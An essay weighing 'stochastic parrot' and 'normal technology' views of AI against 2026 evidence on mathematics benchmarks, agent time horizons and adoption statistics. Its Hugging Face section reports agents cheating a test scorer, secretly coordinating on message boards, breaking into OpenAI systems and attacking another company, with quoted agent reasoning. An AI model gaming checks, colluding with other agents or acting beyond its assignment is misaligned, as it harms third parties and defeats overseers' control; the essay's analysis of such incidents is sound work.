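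Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, has a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and keeps most of its problems private. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, would take a specialist a long time to solve. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI system had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

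The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in between. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so the test is less independent than one would like. But errors in the problems can't account for most of an increase this large. The result is strong evidence against the view that models can only do school exercises. It doesn't show whether they can solve problems that no one has solved before, because the people who wrote the Tier 4 problems knew the answers.

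The problems in ARC-AGI-3 are even less like those in a textbook. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built the test from small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

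On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that its standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the other uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context window. Managing that text better raised the score by 37 points. The lower score is the right one for comparing models, while the higher one shows what a finished system can do, because companies sell models together with a harness.

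Developers can train a model on similar games once they have seen what a test looks like, so part of the increase since March may come from practice. But a model that has practiced on some games must still work out the rules of others, and if it has learned how to explore an unfamiliar game, it can use that method on new ones.

### Problems nobody had solved

A problem that really is open is the clearest test for recall, because nobody can have put its solution on the web. The hard part is then checking the answer. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had found but kept encrypted. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published the attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the group decrypted its answers, experts began to question several solutions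 that had looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days.

A computer can check a model's proof if the model writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to trust the model or follow its argument.

Epoch and Bloom used Lean for a benchmark of open problems, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet.

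*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Epoch's tests of five models on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), finding a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. These attempts brought the number of solved problems to five and cost more than $220,000 in total.

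| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved some important open problems but failed in all 172 attempts at the others, which were the majority. The successes don't look like luck. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which would happen less than 2% of the time if it had only an even chance on each.

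The 3% probably understates what Astra can do in mathematics, because the benchmark requires a Lean proof as well as an idea. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in an 18-page argument. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the paper could cite. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI's release that month accounted for many of these solutions.

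### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems, written by an unreleased model, and grouped them into 372 results. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model produced something worth publishing on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI claims complete solutions for 63% of the 372 results and special cases for another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which a system could in principle find by trying many candidates. Most of the others prove something about every case, which a system can't do just by trying candidates.

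The number of correct results is still uncertain. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third, perhaps because OpenAI kept adding proofs. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

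Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement is the famous problem and not an easier one that resembles it. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier results from OpenAI. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code for the company's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, on the equations for fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code is probably still a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

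Lean also doesn't show how a model found a proof. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the result. This is sensible advice about how much help the model had. But even with a lot of help, the model couldn't have recalled an unknown proof, because the proof wasn't in its training text.

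The best-checked result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who developed it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had ruled out zeros in part of the region where they might lie, but Alpöge's proof covers the whole hypothesis.

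Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own check of the proof in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main library also certified the statement and the proof.

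Claude did this with Alpöge, who built on a related result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969 in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model can contribute new mathematics, but weak evidence that it can choose the approach to a great problem without a mathematician.

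### Research without an answer key

Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a program can check whether they have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents could not have read the answers anywhere. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

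Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have written a paper on a question may judge a different answer harshly. Even so, the agents could do the technical work and still fail to produce research that experts accepted. A mathematician in Tennessee makes a related point in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a commentary on the Riemann proof. He credits the mathematics behind fast MRI scans to people who asked the right question, which he thinks current models would not have been able to do. His example is a guess about what models would have done, so it is weaker evidence than the few results from Kirgis and colleagues.

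### What a defender of the images can still say

Language models' apparent reasoning doesn't always break down on unfamiliar problems, at least in mathematics. One model disproved a conjecture that everyone who tried had failed to resolve, which rules out the cruder readings of the parrot and autocomplete images, in which a model can only repeat text it has seen or return the usual continuation of familiar text. Chiang inferred from GPT-3's failures at arithmetic that such models hold a superficial approximation of their subjects, like a blurry copy of the web, but such a copy couldn't include a proof that wasn't on the web.

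Narrower claims are compatible with a model solving open problems. Such a model could still have more trouble producing unlikely answers than likely ones, as McCoy and colleagues expect, or recall obscure facts as poorly as the blurry JPEG comparison suggests.

Defenders of the stochastic parrot image can reply that it never excluded recombination. Bender says that "stochastic" already allows for sentences nobody has written before, and some of OpenAI's results are well described as recombination. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra. One improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a box in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. It relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, but the argument was presented as original. Another combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers to show that a certain kind of group exists. Scientific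 American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* attributes the achievement to patience in putting together pieces of the literature rather than a great intellectual leap.

Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, was more generous and called the result on groups "creative and at the same time elementary". Mathematicians combine earlier ideas too. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American during First Proof that "nothing in math is totally without precedent". Describing a model as a recombiner of ideas, or of tokens, therefore reveals little about its limits.

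The word "haphazardly" in the 2021 definition is harder to defend. Lean can pick out correct proofs, but a model combining steps at random would be very unlikely to produce a long one. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible options at each step, and only one sequence works. There are 10⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to try. To find the right one in about one attempt in 1,000, a model would have to choose correctly 87% of the time at each step. Whatever generates the proofs must therefore make correct ones likely enough to turn up within a budget of $300.

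Another way to defend the deflationary view is to stop disputing what models can do. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of AI, accepts in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. He denies that this shows thought or understanding. The same could be said of a proof that passes Lean's checks. His position is consistent with everything in this record, but only because it no longer predicts what a model will be unable to do.

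A defender could still predict that models will combine existing ideas but won't introduce fundamentally new ones. The evidence on this is mixed. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude used in a recent proof about the limits of computation. But applying a known tool in an unexpected place is still recombination, even when it is done very well. Mathematicians will have to understand the new proofs to find out whether any of them contains a fundamentally new idea, and Alpöge describes the machine-written draft of his proof as more than 250,000 pages long.

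## Whether AI agents pursue goals

A model that proves a new theorem usually does so because somebody asked it to. That doesn't settle whether such a system ever works toward something nobody asked for. The deflationary images suggest that it doesn't. A parrot has nothing to say, autocomplete waits for someone to type, and a JPEG does nothing. A normal technology can do a lot of damage, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep it under control.

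Comparisons to a parrot, autocomplete or a blurry JPEG fit a chatbot better than an agent. An agent's harness supplies each new prompt automatically, so a model that only completes text can take hundreds of actions after a single instruction. Whether those actions serve a goal depends partly on what counts as having a goal.

### Three kinds of agency

People use "agency" for several abilities that don't always go together. One is acting over many steps. A player piano strikes thousands of notes in the right order, but it doesn't adapt if a string breaks. Another is pursuing an aim when conditions change. A ship's autopilot does this in a small way, because it adjusts the rudder to hold its course when the wind changes. A third is having aims of one's own. Neither machine has these, since a person chose the tune and the course, but the ship's captain does, because she can decide that the voyage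 isn't worth making.

In 1890, the psychologist William James described a test for whether something pursues a goal. Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo soon finds another way to reach her. His goal stays the same while his route changes. The test doesn't require consciousness, and how fully a system passes it depends on how many kinds of obstacle the system can get around.

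### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task an agent can finish by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. For most of them, it also pays skilled professionals to do the same work and records how long they take when they succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

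P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *t* is the time a person needs to finish the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, a value invented for illustration. The agent then has a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task, an 80% chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour task.

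The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, so few could show where a stronger model would start to fail.

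METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

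Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, equal steps were close to equally hard, so the finding hardly changes how to interpret the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

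A bigger problem is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that agents' horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. He writes that their horizons at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

Time horizons are good evidence that agents can act over many steps, at least when a program can check the result. They are also some evidence that agents can pursue an aim when conditions change, because debugging a complex system takes more than a fixed list of actions, and early errors would ruin most long attempts if agents couldn't recover from them. They don't show whether agents have aims of their own, because METR chose the aim of every task.

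### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, examine the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

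The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and said that any other approach would fail. But the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents given one of these programs usually started looking for ways to cheat.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but many of them didn't simply hand these in. They had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, and the answers would have earned full marks, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

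The agents also generated text acknowledging that the attack was outside their assignment. Wijk and colleagues published one agent's reasoning, which included the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage from the investigation quoted under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

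Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others, running risky experiments near the end of their budgets so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The evidence about motive comes largely from text that the agents generated before acting, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, as Claude's explanation of how it adds numbers was. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. But the agents' actions fit the stated motive, since they continued after they had the answers, and an agent that only wanted the answers would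 have had little reason to do so.

Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator access to one on 26 June. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the events after 13 July or whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern, but they mention reports that other companies' agents had also set up unauthorized message boards.

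### Bad engineering or goal-directed behaviour

Many headlines about Hugging Face said that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. The critic Eryk Salvaggio thinks so. He argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that OpenAI turned off the safety mechanisms, set tasks that had no answer, gave the agents no way to quit, and left them an indirect route to the internet. He calls the result 'less "rogue," more "off leash."'

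Salvaggio objects to the word "rogue" because it shifts attention from the company to the model. In Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*, he writes that people should first ask which human decisions optimized the model to behave this way. An AIhub feature makes a similar point about agents in general, arguing that people make it easier to deflect responsibility when they mistake a system's ability to function independently for moral agency.

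The design of rewards could also explain much of this behaviour. Suppose 95 of every 100 training problems have an honest solution, and on the other five the model earns a reward only if it fools the checker. A model that gives up when honest methods fail can earn at most 95 rewards, while one that resorts to cheating can earn 100. Reinforcement learning would therefore strengthen cheating, although nobody intended it. Whether this happened at OpenAI is unknown, because the investigators' agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

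Salvaggio is right that OpenAI was responsible, but he overstates how much it turned off. Both models had filters against cyberattacks disabled, or would have needed them disabled for the test to make sense. But as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, neither was a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with any request. Disabling a filter also doesn't explain why the agents tried to do what it would have blocked.

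Other commentators think "rogue" is accurate. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* calls the incident an early example of a rogue AI system, because the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without anyone's knowledge or approval. It adds that the models never left OpenAI's computers, so people could still have found the machines running them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot".

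The agents were pursuing an aim by James's test. They looked for other routes when the permitted one was closed, and switched approaches when one stalled. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, though it may have run out of budget. A loss of interest is what one would expect if the attack were a means to something else.

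The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Salvaggio asks who is to blame, while people who worry about goal-directed systems ask what such a system will do next. If an owner trains a dog to attack and leaves the gate open, the owner is to blame when it bites the postman, but the dog still went after him. Salvaggio's own phrase "off leash" fits this example, since a leash restrains something that can act on its own.

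It is much less clear that the agents had aims of their own. They were pursuing a passing mark, which was the test's measure of success, though in a way the instructions forbade. Helping other agents cheat was further from what the instructions asked for, but an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Better evidence would be a system that worked toward the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks, including unscored ones. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, but the boards were more likely a means to another goal than a goal in themselves.

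Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that agents trained for a single objective would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations. These agents were ineffective in that they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied, but they were also dangerous, because they broke into another company.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) helps explain what the two sides disagree about by distinguishing three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people calculate what it will do from the state of its parts. From the design stance, they assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they attribute beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act on them. Few people could predict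 a chess program's moves by tracing its circuits, but a good player can predict many of them by assuming that the program "wants" to win.

Someone who took the design stance toward OpenAI's agents might have expected them to use the permitted method or report failure. Assuming instead that the agents wanted a passing mark and believed the scorer checked their methods, an observer could have predicted that they would keep working after they had the answers. The scorer did not check their methods, so the agents' false belief explains the extra work, and the scorer's actual behavior does not.

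For Dennett, if treating a system as having goals reliably predicts its behaviour, and no simpler description does as well, then it has goals in the only sense that matters. John Searle, another philosopher, distinguished really having a goal from merely behaving as if one did. Water running downhill behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom, but it isn't looking for anything. A follower of Dennett can answer that we can already predict where the water will go from gravity and the shape of the hill, so talk of goals adds nothing. Treating AI agents as having goals, however, makes their behaviour much easier to predict.

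There are two reasons for caution. The investigators worked out the agents' motives afterwards, and it is easier to find a goal that explains past behaviour than to predict new behaviour. The agents' aims also varied, so any one goal would fit some of them better than others. One agent abandoned an experiment because it might have spoiled the agent's own result, while others knowingly gave up theirs.

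In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest instead thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which an honest player chooses an object at the start. A chatbot playing the part of such a person can say that it has thought of something and answer each question consistently without having settled on anything. If the software generates the final answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

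The agents' messages read much like a story. When the agents found each other, one wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others wrote about peers, sacrifice and the good of the collective. People have written plenty of fiction about prisoners who find a way to communicate and plan an escape. On the role-play account, the model may have been continuing that kind of story without wanting to escape or wanting anything at all.

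This is plausible but not reassuring. Shanahan and his colleagues warned that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a real person under threat, especially if it can use tools. Hugging Face's systems were just as compromised whether the agents were pursuing a goal or playing characters who pursued one.

The difference matters more for prediction. If the agents were playing a role that the situation suggested, changing the wording of their instructions or removing other agents' messages should have changed their behaviour greatly. If training had given the model a general tendency to seek passing marks, that tendency should have survived these changes. Researchers could test this by running the same model under many instructions. The investigators couldn't do so with the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it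 and restricted access after the incident.

### Stochastic flocks

Salvaggio (2026) had already adapted the parrot image to agents five months before the attack, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. He wrote that the parrot frame "holds" for language models, but that agentic systems stack parrots into "a stochastic flock" whose members' outputs feed into one another. He compared this to programs that trade shares at high speed.

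He accepted that agents are useful and can rewrite code until it works. He thought critics were wrong to dwell on chatbots' blunders, since systems that don't work "would pose no threat to labor". He worried that errors accumulate unnoticed. For example, a small town might use an agent to write a program that schedules rubbish collection, and find out too late that the program sends residents' requests to a file it deletes every night.

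Salvaggio later explained in *on flocks* why he was stepping back from the parrot frame for agentic systems. An Anthropic executive had posted a diagram in which copies of Claude regulated other copies of Claude. Salvaggio thought the diagram vindicated the idea of flocks, but he no longer wanted to defend the parrot in that context. When he had defended it at a conference in San Francisco, people often stopped listening when they heard the phrase "stochastic parrot". Mitchell's essay also made him doubt that flocks were the right extension of the metaphor. And because Bender had criticized his attempt to reclaim the term "AI", he suspected that he was the wrong person to defend her work in his own words.

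Bender replied that the hostility to the phrase was "not unrelated to misogyny", and Salvaggio agreed. She also asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. He still thought the parrot was a sound description of a language model, and his reasons for walking away did not include agents turning out to understand language or have goals. In his August essay on the Hugging Face attack, he again described agent swarms as "many, many stochastic parrots".

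The flock image does help explain how one agent's harmful idea could spread to hundreds of others in the attack. Salvaggio points out that 1,200 agents are largely one model run 1,200 times. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on some harmful idea. The chance that at least one run does so is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and if the agents can exchange messages, the others can then copy it. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face after one found a weakness and another showed it could be exploited.

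Unlike a flock of starlings, which has no leader, these agents had coordinators. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others claimed ownership of tasks, placed holds on shared resources and vetoed one another's plans, though they sometimes ignored the vetoes. Their behavior resembled that of a badly run company more than that of a flock. *Stochastic flock* (Making Science Public, June 2026) had noted that some agentic systems have a layer that directs the rest, so people need to watch the orchestrators as well as the flock.

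It also quotes an objection from a commenter on Bluesky. A flock can do things that no single bird intends, so calling agents a flock seems to concede that the whole can do what its parts can't, which the parrot image denied. Salvaggio can accept this and keep his view of meaning, since nobody thinks a market understands the results it produces. But then the parrot image is no longer a reason to feel reassured about how agents behave. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

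## Whether AI's effects arrive as slowly as predicted

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a forecast that AI would change the economy slowly, over decades. Nobody can confirm it yet, but it would be in serious trouble if most firms had already reorganized around AI and output had jumped.

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank match each of his four stages with a type of evidence. Benchmarks measure invention, "uplift studies" measure how much a product helps its users, surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. Benchmark scores have risen very fast, but that is consistent with the thesis, so the other three types of evidence matter more.

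### Counting users and counting hours

A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this reflected curious people trying something new, and that a year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users. The slowdown didn't last, and by September 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users. Even allowing for different ways of counting, that is about a sixfold increase in less than three years.

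Their other objection, that "deployment is not diffusion", has held up better. The number of people who can use a capability doesn't show how many do, for how long or for what. For example, almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to one automatically. A badly designed menu had therefore caused part of what looked like slow human learning, and a change to the product fixed it.

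The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods and services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the answers, weighting firms by number of employees, to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had recently fallen by one percentage point to 11%. However, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September. A dip of a few months was a poor basis for declaring that adoption had stalled.

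The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, on this broader question, 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months.

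AI doesn't seem to be taking firms by surprise. According to TechInformed, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Adoption was slower than managers expected at first and is now about as fast as they expect.

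If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. That looks much faster than the spread of electric motors, which took roughly two decades to go from 5% to 50% of the mechanical power in American factories, but the two measures differ. A firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas the figure for motors is the share of power they supplied. Hours of work are a closer equivalent. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures from a quarterly survey of American workers by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

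| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 1.39 times |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% | 1.54 times |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.38 times |

Dividing the second row by the first gives the share of a typical user's working hours in which AI helps, which rose from 14.5% to 16.1%, or from 5.8 to 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the growth therefore came from new users, and existing users used AI only slightly more. Adoption looks much more extensive when measured by users than by hours, because two in five workers use AI but about 94% of all working hours don't involve it.

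The last row, the share of work hours saved, matters most for the economy. Suppose we count AI as transformative once it saves 10% of all work hours, an arbitrary threshold. The share rose by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach 10% around 2049, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage, about 20% a year, it will reach 10% in 2034. Two data points are too few to show which pattern holds, and workers' estimates of the time they save are rough.

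Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. They measured each technology's spread from the launch of its first mass-market product and found that generative AI had spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster than both the computer and the internet overall. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the share had reached 54.6% by 2025.

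Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison of adoption rates ignores how much people used each technology and what it cost. A family that paid for a computer in the early 1980s had made a serious commitment, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. This is a good reason not to treat the two rates as equal, but the low cost of chatbots is also a real difference between the technologies. People could start using AI quickly because computers and the internet were already widespread.

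Use is also uneven across tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that AI is used by at least a fifth of workers in over 80% of occupations and on over 40% of job tasks, but by at least half of workers in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of tasks. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a similar gap among 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who join such a programme are probably keener than most, so the gap is more informative than the 86%.

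Less evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about high-consequence tasks. They cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, often for work such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. That growth is slow, but the survey covers only one profession, in a period before reasoning models were common.

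### Whether faster work becomes more output

Programmers took up AI early, so effects on output should appear in software first. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR had experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers had expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

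METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

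If developers withhold tasks that AI helps with, the trial will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI helps with, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 17%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put more people off taking part.

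METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially. The size of the speedup is unclear. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. But in March 2025, developers in METR's own trial were working more slowly with AI, though these were not the people surveyed. METR's staff, who knew about the slowdown, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

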